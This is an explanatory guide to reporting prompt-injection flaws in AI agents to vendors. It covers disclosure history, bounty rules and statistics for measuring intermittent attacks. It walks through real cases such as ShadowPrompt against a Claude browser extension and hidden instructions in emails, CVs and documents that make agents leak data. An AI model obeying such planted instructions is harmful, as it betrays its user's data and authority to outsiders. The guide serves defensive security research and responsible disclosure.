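# Reporting prompt-injection flaws in AI agents to vendors: duplicate reports, deadlines and publication

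## What vulnerability disclosure and prompt injection are

In vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a security flaw in a product tells the people who can fix it and, eventually, the people who use it. Its customs developed for ordinary software such as operating systems, web servers and databases. Since 2022, researchers have also applied them to prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. Prompt injection is most serious in AI agents, products in which a model can use tools, for instance to read mail, run code or browse the web. Some disclosure customs suit these flaws well, but others rest on assumptions about software that don't hold for language models. In those cases, a researcher and a vendor can disagree in good faith about whether a report is new or whether a change fixes the flaw.

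### The path of a report

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The guide is from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates between researchers and vendors. Implicit policies matter for AI agents because a vendor may never have written down that a mail assistant must not forward the inbox to a stranger.

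In the usual process, called coordinated disclosure, a researcher writes up the flaw and sends it privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the vendor does not answer or several vendors share the problem. The vendor then does triage, its first assessment of whether the report is valid, new, in scope and serious. If the report passes, engineers build and test a fix, and the researcher often checks it. The vendor then issues a security advisory, a public notice of the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy, and the researcher publishes an account of the finding. Finally, whoever runs the software installs the fix. If the vendor stalls, the researcher can fall back on a disclosure deadline, the date after which the researcher will publish whether or not a fix exists.

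The vendor gains time, which Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) says a large company wants because an update that fails in even 1% of tests could affect millions of customers. The researcher gets the flaw fixed, usually receives some credit and sometimes money, and keeps the right to publish. Users get a fix at the same time as they learn of the flaw, but until then they keep using the product without being told it is vulnerable.

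### From secrecy to full disclosure to a compromise

Schneier recounts in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001) that in the early years of networked computing, researchers reported flaws to vendors privately and waited. CERT, founded in 1988, verified reports, alerted vendors and published only once a fix existed. Vendors therefore had no reason to hurry. Some threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and many flaws stayed open for years. Angry researchers responded with full disclosure. They published everything at once, often with working attack code and sometimes without telling the vendor, to embarrass vendors into fixing the flaws.

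Scott Culp, who ran the Microsoft team that receives vulnerability reports, argued in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) that publishing instructions for exploiting flaws did more harm than good. He pointed to five computer worms from the preceding year. All of them exploited flaws for which researchers had published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published code down to the file names. Schneier answered that attackers have sometimes known of a flaw for months or years before the vendor found out, and that under a return to secrecy, vendors would go back to denying flaws and delaying fixes. But he wanted researchers to give the vendor a few weeks' notice and then publish as promised, and he condemned handing out easy-to-use attack tools.

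The compromise was to notify the vendor first and threaten to publish. In a later essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a "Damned Good Idea"*, Schneier argued that a credible threat to publish works almost as well as publication, but only as long as researchers are willing to carry it out. Vendors called this arrangement "responsible disclosure". Microsoft replaced "responsible" with "coordinated" in 2010 because the two camps would never agree on who was being responsible. It also allowed details to be released before a patch if attacks were already under way, which outsiders can observe for themselves. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes coordinated disclosure as today's de facto practice, nearly always with a fixed period for the vendor, though the length of that period is disputed. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* also lists a middle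 course called limited disclosure, in which the researcher publishes enough for users to protect themselves but withholds the working attack.

Culp's evidence is good, but it depends on people being slow to install patches. He reports that patches for the worms' targets had been available for as much as a year, and few people had installed them. A vendor that hosts an AI agent on its own servers can install a fix for everybody at once, so this part of the case against publication mostly doesn't apply to hosted agents. The old worry about vendors with no reason to hurry still applies.

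Machine-learning researchers who found an attack on an algorithm, by contrast, tended to publish it without warning anyone who built or used the algorithm. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) calls this a "zero notification paradigm" and predicts that it will clash with the norms of vulnerability disclosure once such an attack affects a widely used product.

### Policies, bounties and closing labels

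A disclosure policy is a vendor's written statement of where to send reports, what the vendor promises in return and when the researcher may publish. HackerOne runs reporting programmes for vendors, and the standard policy in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* makes typical promises. It commits a vendor to deal with reports in a reasonable time and to coordinate publication so that neither side surprises the other. A bug bounty is a programme that pays for valid vulnerability reports within a published scope, though real flaws can fall outside that scope.

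When triage or repair ends, somebody closes the report with a label. The wording varies from platform to platform, but four labels account for most of what a researcher will see:

- Resolved. The vendor has fixed the flaw and, under HackerOne's *Report States*, nobody should be able to reproduce it any more. Anyone who gets round the fix has to file a new report.
- Duplicate. The vendor says that an earlier report or internal ticket already covers the flaw. HackerOne also allows the label where a single fix disposes of several reports, which leaves vendors a good deal of room.
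- Informative. The vendor finds the report accurate but not in need of a security fix. That can mean the flaw is trivial, or that the vendor has decided to live with the risk.
- Out of scope. The report concerns a product or a kind of flaw that the programme excludes. HackerOne often files such reports as informative. Its competitor Bugcrowd has a separate label, and Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* tells vendors to point to the exact line of the brief that rules the report out.

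A report closed as "duplicate" or "informative" may still be correct. Bugcrowd's *Understanding substates* lists "informational" submissions as both valid and rejected in the same table. The label also affects a researcher's standing. On HackerOne, a resolved report adds seven reputation points, an informative one adds none, and one closed as "not applicable" because it has no reproducible issue subtracts five. On programmes that Intigriti manages, the platform's own triage staff may close a report as duplicate, informative or out of scope without forwarding it to the vendor (*Submission states & close reasons*).

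### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. He later said that both arise from software that joins strings of text together. A developer writes an instruction ("summarise this message"), the application adds somebody else's words to it, and the model receives both as a single piece of text.

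In direct prompt injection, the attacker types malicious instructions into the application. This mostly affects the attacker's own session, and the aim is often to extract something like the developer's hidden instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in content that the agent reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a code comment, so the victim is someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and tested it on real products. They hid instructions on a web page from human visitors, and Microsoft's Bing Chat followed them when it read the page from the browser's sidebar. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the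 recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate.

Jailbreaking is an attack on the model's own safety training, in which a user tries to get an answer that the developer has trained the model to refuse. It need not involve a third party's text. Willison, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. However, two standard catalogues, OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, file jailbreaking under prompt injection, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. A researcher who uses the wrong term may have a report rejected, because OpenAI (2026), announcing a bounty for safety flaws, accepted injection by third parties but put jailbreaks out of scope.

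A misled model becomes a security problem mostly because of its tools. A chatbot without tools can do harm only by giving its user a false or manipulative answer, but an agent can also send emails, run code or open web pages. David C's rule of thumb for estimating the damage is to imagine that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. Security engineers have long called this kind of program a confused deputy, because it has broad powers and uses them on behalf of someone who has none. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private information, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them closes that route to theft, even if the model is still just as easy to mislead.

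### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Many websites keep their data in a database that accepts commands in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's input directly into a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the input separately from the command, so the database treats anything the visitor types as data.

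Disclosure customs fit a flaw like that very well. An engineer can point to the one query that contains it and reproduce it reliably. A patch removes it, and the vendor can list the affected versions.

Prompt-injection flaws are rarely separate from one another. David C argues that a model has no separate channels for data and instructions and only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far. The weakness therefore belongs to the model, and every product built on it inherits the weakness. Two researchers who hijack the same agent, one through an email and the other through a calendar entry, may have found two flaws or one, depending on how the vendor counts. In *FLARE-AI*, a study of twelve systems for reporting AI flaws, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add that some flaws affect many companies' systems at once, and that recipients do not by default pass reports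 on to one another.

Prompt-injection flaws are also hard to reproduce reliably, since the same text may hijack an agent on one run and fail on the next. OpenAI's safety bounty therefore accepts only attacks that work at least 50% of the time. An attack that works once in ten tries would not qualify, but it would still be useful to an attacker who can send a thousand emails.

Attempts succeed even less often against the newest models. Willison reports that in a July 2026 evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of the company's models running in its coding agent with a protective mode switched on. In a public challenge that year, some 6,000 attempts by email failed to extract a secret from an assistant built on an older Anthropic model. Both results are impressive, but Willison seems right to caution about the second that a cleverer attacker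 might still succeed. Greater resistance also complicates reporting, because a new model may resist the reported wording while a different wording still works.

David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully stop prompt injection the way parameterised queries stop SQL injection. Developers can train models to prioritise their instructions, mark outside text as data, or filter suspicious content. Each of these lowers the odds of a successful attack, but none creates the missing boundary between instructions and data. In a typical case from July 2026, Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word copy them into new documents, which then spread the attack. Microsoft had 144 days to work on it before publication, and Willison notes that no mitigation covered the full class of attack. Such changes are often partial fixes that block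 the reported attack but leave its root cause in place, so HackerOne's definition of "resolved" is awkward to apply to them.

In a database advisory, a vendor can tell users to upgrade from one numbered release to the next, but AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that the name "Claude" alone covers several model families, versions, modes and routes of access, including other companies' products. A developer needs to know which combination the researcher used to repair a flaw, yet most reporting forms in the study collected only the model's name.

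Much of this changes when the flaw lies in the code around the model. Anthropic's Claude has a tool for opening web pages, which the company had restricted to addresses from the user or Claude's own search tool to prevent leaks. Ayush Paul discovered that the tool would also follow links on pages it had already opened, which let a hostile site extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed that permission. Because the flaw was one rule in one tool, the patch closed that route for good. The complete attack could fail on a given run because the site still had to deceive the model, but an engineer could check the faulty rule every time without relying on the model's judgement.

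Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes a similar case from April 2025. ChatGPT's website accepted prompts from a link's URL, so clicking a link could run an attacker's instructions in the victim's session. OpenAI fixed this with ordinary web engineering, by adding checks against automatic submission. The assumption about versions holds for agents that people install on their own machines, but it holds less well for a hosted service like ChatGPT, because users seldom see a version number, whichever part was at fault.

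### Preamble's report to OpenAI, 2022

Most of these difficulties arose with the first known private report of prompt injection, which was made before the flaw had a name. On 3 May 2022 Preamble, an AI security company, told OpenAI in writing that crafted text could override the instructions given to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and ideas for reducing the risk on 19 May, then kept the matter private, as was customary.

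In September Riley Goodside, a data scientist at the company Copy.ai, showed the same weakness publicly on Twitter. Within days, according to press reports in the AI Incident Database, Twitter users had hijacked a GPT-3 bot that posted about remote work. Preamble released its correspondence on 22 September, 142 days after the first email. Its researcher Jon Cefalu, commenting under Schneier's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), said it did so because of the news coverage and because the attack was being used in the wild. Microsoft had written an exception for the second reason into its policy twelve years earlier. Cefalu claims to have discovered the flaw first, and *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, gives the same order of events.

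Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* (2025) attributes the outcome to the lack of a "quick, easy fix" for GPT-3, so the flaw was still there when other people found it. Private reporting is supposed to give the vendor time to release a patch, but in this case no patch was coming.

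## Preparing a report: locating the flaw and showing that it works

The flaw that Preamble reported lay entirely in how GPT-3 processed text. An attack on an AI agent usually also passes through a lot of ordinary software, some of which the vendor can often repair within weeks. So before filing a report, a researcher should work out which component failed and how often the attack succeeds.

### Splitting an attack into four parts

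Lecture slides from UT Austin describe every attack on an agent as pairing a source with a sink. The source is something an outsider can write, such as an email or a web page. The sink is a capability that can do damage, such as a command line or a network connection. The slides credit this framing to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which also observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. In a vulnerability report, it helps to separate two more things that lie between source and sink: whether the model follows the injected instructions, and what the user has authorized the agent to do.

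Suppose a mail assistant reads a message with a hidden instruction, searches the mailbox for a contract and sends the text to an outside web address. The researcher can take this attack apart as follows:

1. Entry: where does the hostile text get in? Trace it back to the first place where an outsider could write it, and find out whether the product passes it to the model as outside content or as the user's own words. Here the entry is the body of an email. A harmless sentence in the same place, which the assistant can then quote back, confirms that the model sees it.
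2. Obedience: why does the model follow the text? Run the same task with the hostile message and with a clean copy. If the assistant goes looking for contracts in both cases, the hidden instruction was not the cause.
3. Authority: what may the agent do without asking? List the accounts, files and tools it can reach. Then type the request as the user and note whether the product asks for approval. If the assistant searches the whole mailbox straight away, the attacker did not need to get past any permission check.
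4. Exit: how does the data leave, or the action take effect? As the user, ask the agent to send a made-up string to a web address that the researcher controls. If the string arrives and no confirmation appeared, the exit is open.

Some products apply stricter rules once an agent has read outside content, so an action that works when a user requests it directly may still fail in an attack. The reporter therefore has to run the complete attack at least once. Separate tests of each step are still useful to an engineer, because most of them give the same result on nearly every run. Only the test of whether the agent obeys the injected instruction needs repeated runs to measure how often it succeeds.

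### Which parts a vendor can repair

Ordinary engineering works best at limiting what the agent is allowed to do and where it can send data. A vendor can narrow the agent's permissions, require approval before it sends anything, or block addresses that neither the user nor the vendor has approved. Each measure makes the agent somewhat less convenient, and a vendor may reply that the agent is meant to reach outside addresses, since a browsing agent has to open web pages. The report then has to explain why this particular use of that access goes beyond anything the user agreed to.

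A vendor can close an injection's entry point if outsiders should never have been able to write there. But a mail assistant has to read mail from strangers, so the vendor can't close that entry point without removing the feature. It can still strip out invisible text or label the message as untrusted.

Vendors can reduce a model's obedience to injected instructions only by making the model more resistant, since no patch can supply the missing boundary between instructions and data. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes how OpenAI trains a model to act as an attacker and search for multi-step attacks on its browser agent. When the model finds a new class of successful attacks, OpenAI trains the agent against them and uses records of the attacks to strengthen the monitoring and instructions around the agent. This can make an attack much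 rarer, but Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

A report that shows only that the agent obeyed an injected instruction gives the vendor another training example. If the report also shows that the agent sends data to an address nobody approved, the vendor has a specific rule to change and can test the change.

### ShadowPrompt: two flaws with two owners

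Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome puts an assistant in a sidebar that can read pages, run code in them and act on websites for the user. The extension has over 3 million users. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security firm Koi, found that any website could send the assistant instructions as if the user had typed them. The victim only had to visit the page. The Hacker News (2026) reported the attack under the name ShadowPrompt.

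Koi described two flaws. The first was that the extension's list of trusted origins, the web addresses from which it would accept a prompt, included every subdomain of claude.ai. Anthropic had built this channel for a demonstration shown to new users. One subdomain hosted a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that checks whether a visitor is human, from another company, Arkose Labs. The second flaw was in an outdated version of that puzzle, still online, which allowed cross-site scripting. This is an old kind of web flaw in which an outsider's code runs on a page with the same trust as the page itself. A hostile site could load the old puzzle invisibly, run code inside it and pass a prompt to the extension.

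The entry was a message channel that outsiders should never have been able to reach. The authority came from the user's own browser, including any accounts logged in there. To demonstrate the exit, Koi stole an access token for a Google account, which lets its holder into the victim's mail, files and contacts. Koi says an attacker could also have exported the victim's chats with Claude or sent emails in the victim's name.

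In ShadowPrompt, the extension presented the attacker's prompt as a request from the user, so Claude had little reason to distrust it. Even a model that perfectly resisted hostile web pages might have complied. ShadowPrompt still counts as prompt injection, but the error about the prompt's source was in the extension's code.

Koi published these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2025 | Koi reports the attack to Anthropic through HackerOne |
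| 27 December 2025 | Anthropic confirms the report and completes triage |
| 15 January 2026 | Anthropic releases a fixed extension that accepts prompts only from the exact claude.ai origin |
| 18 January 2026 | Koi verifies that its attack fails and that the new version rejects other origins with an error |
| 27 January 2026 | Anthropic closes the report |
| 29 January 2026 | Anthropic reopens it because the Arkose flaw still endangers people with older versions of the extension |
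| 3 February 2026 | Koi reports the scripting flaw to Arkose Labs through HackerOne |
| 4 February 2026 | Arkose Labs confirms the flaw |
| 6 February 2026 | Arkose Labs completes triage |
| 19 February 2026 | Arkose Labs fixes the flaw, and its server now refuses requests for the old component |
| 24 February 2026 | Koi retests everything and finds all issues resolved; the report closes |

Anthropic's fix took 20 days and the whole case took 60. Koi rightly praised the company's response. Either repair was enough to break the attack, but the new extension protected only those who had installed it, so Koi told users to check for version 1.0.41 or later. Arkose's repair protected everyone at once because the puzzle ran on a server. On its own, however, it would have left the extension trusting every other page under claude.ai, including any with an undiscovered scripting flaw. Even after both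 repairs, a scripting flaw on the main claude.ai site would presumably give an attacker the same channel again.

Koi's timeline lists no report to Arkose until 39 days after the first report to Anthropic. Arkose fixed its part 16 days later. A December report that listed the two flaws separately and named the owner of each might have allowed the case to close several weeks sooner.

### Testing on one's own accounts and data

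In its rules of engagement, Microsoft encourages researchers to create a few test accounts or trial tenants (separate customer environments) to show that one account can reach another's data. It forbids using those accounts to reach data that is not wholly the researcher's own. Anyone who comes across customer data must stop and contact the company. For Microsoft's consumer assistant, the *Copilot Bounty Program* also asks researchers to include "MSOBB" in the account name where possible, to mark the account as used for security research.

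A researcher can demonstrate the flaw using two of their own accounts, one as the attacker and the other as the victim. The victim's account contains invented documents rather than real passwords or contracts, and each document includes its own random string. If one of those strings turns up on a server the researcher controls, it proves that data left the account and identifies the document it came from.

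The injected instruction can be harmless too. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) gave a small open model documents to summarise, planted a request for an inert tool call in them, and counted a success whenever the model produced the call with the attacker's string in it. A researcher can do much the same with a live product by planting an instruction to create an empty draft or open a blank page. The report still has to show what a real attacker could have done, but the tests for authority and exit provide most of that evidence.

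Injected text can also reach people outside the test. A hostile instruction on a public web page can work on any agent that reads it, so the page should be behind a password or on a private server. Folders and calendars used in the test should be private for the same reason. An attack that copies itself into new documents, like the one Måløy found in Word, should be tested in an account that shares nothing with anyone.

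A test may also involve other companies' services, such as a mail provider or a shop, and permission from the agent's vendor doesn't cover those. OpenAI requires tests involving MCP, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, to comply with the terms of any third party involved.

### Measuring an attack that works only some of the time

Most researchers try many wordings before one works. They choose that wording because it succeeded, and some of that success may have been luck, so successes from this phase should not count towards the success rate. Researchers should then fix the wording and the number of trials before counting every result. Each trial needs a fresh session so that the model's earlier output cannot influence it. A more forceful wording also needs to be tested, because it may not work better. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, the model's compliance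 did not rise steadily across six levels of attack that the experimenters had expected to be increasingly effective.

*The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of attacks that make agents leak data, has a good design to copy. The researchers ran each trial twice, once with a clean web page and once with a poisoned one. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent behaved safely on the clean page and leaked data on the poisoned one. For their main comparisons, they ran 20 such pairs for each combination of attack and model.

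Twenty trials give a rougher estimate than many people expect. Suppose an attack succeeds in 12 of them. The observed rate is 60%, but the true rate, the one that would emerge over thousands of trials, could be quite different. *The Framing Gap* expresses this uncertainty with the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

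In this formula, $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of trials, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval, meaning that about 95% of intervals built this way contain the true rate. With $\hat{p} = 0.6$ and $n = 20$, the centre is 58.4% and the margin is 19.7 points, so the interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The formula also gives sensible intervals at the extremes, with 84% to 100% for 20 successes in 20 trials and 0% to 16% for 20 failures. A simpler textbook formula would give a margin of zero in both cases, even though 20 trials are too few to establish the rate exactly.

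A small number of trials can leave it unclear whether an attack meets OpenAI's 50% threshold for hijacking attacks. Twelve successes in 20 attempts is a 60% success rate, but it is compatible with a true rate as low as 39%. OpenAI's announcement does not specify a number of trials. A researcher who wants the whole confidence interval above 50% needs 15 successes in 20, or about 60 in 100. The vendor's own test can also understate an attack's success rate. If the true rate is 60% and the vendor makes five attempts, it will see two or fewer successes about 32% of the time, and might conclude that the attack falls short of the threshold.

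The success rate also depends on the model. An attack in *The Framing Gap* that targeted the agent's choice of tool succeeded in all 20 trials against OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, in 15 of 20 against a small Llama model, and in none against GPT-4o. Those models are old and current ones resist far better, but the difference in results is a good reason to record exactly which model was running.

### When the vendor cannot reproduce the attack

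If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$. If the true success rate is 30%, a vendor who tries the attack five times has a $0.7^5$, or about 17%, chance of seeing it fail every time. At that rate, it takes nine attempts to reach a 95% chance of at least one success.

| True success rate | Chance that five attempts all fail | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
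|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 30% | 17% | 9 |
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 60% | 1% | 4 |

Real attempts are not perfectly independent. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* found them close to independent, but outcomes clustered somewhat when an attacker resent the same prompt, which lowered the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts to 93.6%. The experiment used one very small model, so the size of the effect may differ with other models. It is still safer to treat the numbers in the last column as minimums.

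An answer of "could not reproduce", which GitHub gave one researcher, therefore means little until the vendor says how many attempts it made. By the Wilson formula, five failures in five attempts are compatible with any true success rate from zero to about 43%. A researcher can avoid this problem by stating in the report how many attempts the vendor should make. Someone who measured 12 successes in 20 attempts should plan for the bottom of the interval, 39%, and ask for at least seven attempts.

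If all seven attempts fail, chance is an unlikely explanation, and a difference in conditions is more likely. The vendor may have used another model, an account with fewer permissions or a mode with stricter approvals. It may also have changed the product since the researcher's tests. Longpre and colleagues point out that a flaw in a hosted service may stop being reproducible once the vendor has acted. The researcher should rerun the attack on the day the vendor's answer arrives. If it still works, the vendor needs the new session's details. If not, the researcher can ask what changed and when.

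Logs sometimes make it unnecessary to reproduce an attack. Microsoft asks for the conversation ID of a Copilot session, which the user gets by typing a short command. With that ID, its engineers may be able to examine the run in which the attack succeeded. FLARE-AI's form also has an optional field for such an identifier, alongside measures of statistical reliability.

### What the report should contain

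Vendors have become stricter about evidence. GitHub restructured its bounty programme in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026). Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* (terms dated November 2026) require researchers to verify their findings before submitting them, including anything an AI tool wrote or helped to write. Researchers who submit many reports that no human has checked may lose access to the programme.

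In October, Microsoft (2026) also began grading every bounty report as "Complete" or "Not Complete". A complete report contains clear steps, a reliable and minimal demonstration, the type of flaw, a technical analysis, the affected version, the conditions an attacker needs, and the impact. One missing element makes the report incomplete, and Microsoft bases the grade on the initial submission. In the Copilot programme, an incomplete report earns a tenth of the full award, so the top payment for a critical code-injection flaw drops from $30,000 to $3,000.

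Microsoft wrote that list for software of every kind. For an AI agent, the researcher should record the following during the tests, because some of it is impossible to recover afterwards:

- The product and how the researcher reached it, for instance through a website, a phone app, a browser extension or another company's software. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the reporter's location, since local law can matter.
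- The model and version as the product displays them, with the date and time of each trial. If the product shows no version, the times are the best substitute.
- The mode, such as a setting for longer reasoning or for acting without supervision, and any settings that differ from the defaults.
- The permissions the agent held, including connected accounts and tools.
- Every approval the product showed, what it told the user, and what the user clicked. In ShadowPrompt there were none. If the victim has to approve a request, the report should quote its wording, because a user who agrees to "open this page" has not agreed to send a contract to a stranger.
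- The number of trials, successes and failures, with the results of the clean runs and the session identifiers.
- The actual impact: which data left the test account or which action the agent completed.

A report should separate the harm the researcher demonstrated from the harm the researcher infers. For example, the researcher may have demonstrated that the agent sent the text of one test document to an outside server. The claim that an attacker could read the entire mailbox would still be an inference, though a strong one if the authority test showed that the agent can search all of it. The report also has to show a victim other than the attacker, because Microsoft's Copilot programme does not normally pay for injection that affects only the person who typed it. For agent behaviour outside the categories it lists, OpenAI wants evidence of "plausible and material harm".

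A sentence on what the agent should have done is also worth adding, because the security policy that was broken is often unwritten. Microsoft asked for this explanation in its early 2026 bounty event for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Another sentence can give the researcher's plans for publication. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that these plans are critical for setting priorities, yet of the twelve reporting systems in their survey, only the forms of CERT/CC and Google ask for them.

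### Naming the root cause and the difference from earlier findings

A useful statement of the root cause identifies a component, what it does and what it should do instead. "The root cause is prompt injection" is true of nearly every report in this field, so the vendor learns almost nothing from it, and the new report looks like all the earlier ones. For the first flaw in ShadowPrompt, the statement might read: "The extension accepts prompts from every subdomain of claude.ai. It should accept them only from the pages that need this function." A separate statement would cover the scripting flaw in Arkose's puzzle.

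To find the flawed component, the researcher can change one part of the attack at a time. In the mail example, the researcher first changes the wording. If several quite different messages work, a filter against the original phrase will not fix much. Next, the researcher moves the text from an email to a calendar entry. If the contract still leaks, the flaw is probably not in the email reader. Finally, the researcher tries another way of sending the data out. If data leaves through an automatically loaded image but not through an ordinary link, the likely cause is that the product loads images from unapproved addresses. These trials also suggest which repairs would be only partial fixes.

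An outside researcher can inspect the code of a browser extension, which runs on the user's own computer, but can see little of how a hosted agent works internally. Microsoft therefore asks for the root cause only "to the extent possible". It is better to present an inferred cause as an inference, as in "these trials suggest that the image loader ignores the list of approved addresses", because the vendor's engineers may find that no such list exists.

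The comparison with published findings can use the same four parts. Before filing, the researcher looks for security advisories, blog posts and conference talks on the product and closely related ones, then notes which parts of each similar attack match. The result can be a few short statements that an engineer can check: "The published attack came in through a calendar invitation and sent data out through an image link. The vendor has since blocked such images. This attack comes in through an email and sends data out through a link preview, and it worked in 12 of 20 trials after that fix."

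The comparison is especially important for Microsoft's Copilot programme, which typically pays nothing for flaws that are already public or for patterns where the company is "actively investigating broad mitigations". A new wording for a known attack probably falls under that exclusion, but a missing check on one exit may not, so the report has to make clear which it describes. Google pays bonuses for novelty and report quality, which can raise a $20,000 award to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

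If a single change would stop both the published attack and the new one, the researcher should say so in the report and focus on what is new, such as a more serious impact or evidence that an earlier fix has failed. Microsoft's bounty guidelines allow it to pay the sender of a duplicate report for information the company did not already have.

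## Choosing whom to report to and checking what they accept

A researcher who knows which component failed still has to find out which company maintains it and whether that company accepts reports about AI. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no channel for reporting a flaw at 96 of them (36%).

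### What 264 AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues took their list of companies from product catalogues kept by the market-research firm Gartner. To find each company's policy, they searched bug bounty platforms, the web, and security.txt files, which websites use to tell researchers where to report flaws. They found 168 documents and extracted 422 passages about AI. Two of the researchers independently classified a sample of 100 passages, and their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

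Only 18% of the 264 vendors mentioned AI flaws. Companies that develop their own models did better: 48% mentioned AI and only 8% had no channel. Among data-science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had none. The study sorts the vendors into three profiles:

- Proactive: 46 vendors (17%). Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encouraged AI reports. Another 29, such as Apple and Amazon, had added AI products or attack types to their ordinary lists. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, took AI issues only through a separate, unpaid channel.
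- Silent: 115 vendors (44%). They had a channel, but their policies did not mention AI.
- Restrictive: 103 vendors (39%). These were the 96 without a channel and seven that refused AI reports outright.

The profiles are somewhat approximate. The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refused add up to 53, but the study counts only 48 vendors as mentioning AI.

It is still worth writing to a vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, had no AI rules in its policy but had patched a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection. Vendors in the restrictive group vary more. A start-up may just not have set up a reporting channel and may be glad of an email, whereas Tripadvisor had expressly ruled out attacks on its AI systems.

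### Describing a flaw by its result

Policies mentioned prompt injection 14 times and put it in scope in 10 of those mentions, compared with only 3 of 11 for jailbreaking. These numbers are small enough that a few policy changes would shift the percentages a lot. But the gap fits the distinction between prompt injection, which attacks somebody else's session, and jailbreaking, which attacks the model's safety training.

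Vendors were most consistent about flaws defined by their harm. Policies mentioned unauthorised data access nine times and authorisation failures eight times, always as in scope. A prompt injection that uses an email to make an assistant leak its user's files is also unauthorised data access, so it makes sense to put that result in the report's title, as in "An outsider can read a user's files by sending one email", and to explain the injection further down.

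The study also counted the reasons that vendors gave for excluding AI flaws of all kinds. A researcher can answer some of them in advance:

| Stated reason | Vendors | What the report can offer |
|---|---|---|
| No sufficient demonstrable impact | 8 | Data that left a test account, or an action the agent completed |
| The model is behaving as expected | 7 | An explanation of what the user had and had not authorised |
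| The flaw is not reproducible | 5 | The success rate and the number of trials |
| The risk is low | 4 | A realistic victim, and how little the attacker needs |
| No patch is possible | 2 | A component outside the model that the vendor can change |

GitHub cited low risk and a trade-off between security and usability. That reasoning is harder to answer than a complaint about missing evidence, because the vendor may accept every fact in the report and still prefer the convenient feature.

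### Current rules at five large vendors

The study's data end in August 2025, and some of the rules have changed since. OpenAI was then one of the eight vendors with only a side channel for AI issues, but since March 2026 it has paid for some prompt injections. Anthropic last revised its bounty policy in May 2026, and Microsoft has separate rules for its consumer assistant, Copilot. Google opened a dedicated AI programme in October 2025 and reserves its highest awards for attacks on its flagship products, as SecurityWeek reported. GitHub's entry below is the oldest because it comes from Piao and colleagues' data, and GitHub has since restructured its bounty.

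| Vendor | Where security flaws go | Which prompt injections qualify | Where jailbreaks and harmful content go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | HackerOne | No specific rule; the flaw must be in Anthropic's infrastructure or code, with a working demonstration | A separate email address |
| OpenAI | Safety or security bounty on Bugcrowd | Outside text that hijacks a victim's agent at least half the time and causes a harmful action or a leak of sensitive data | Outside both public bounties; occasional private campaigns |
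| Google | Its AI reward programme | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive data without the user's approval | A reporting function inside each product |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Microsoft's researcher portal | Injection that affects the security of someone other than the attacker, with at least moderate severity | The same portal, under "AI derived harm" |
| GitHub (August 2025) | Its own bounty programme | AI issues did not earn a bounty | A separate, unpaid channel |

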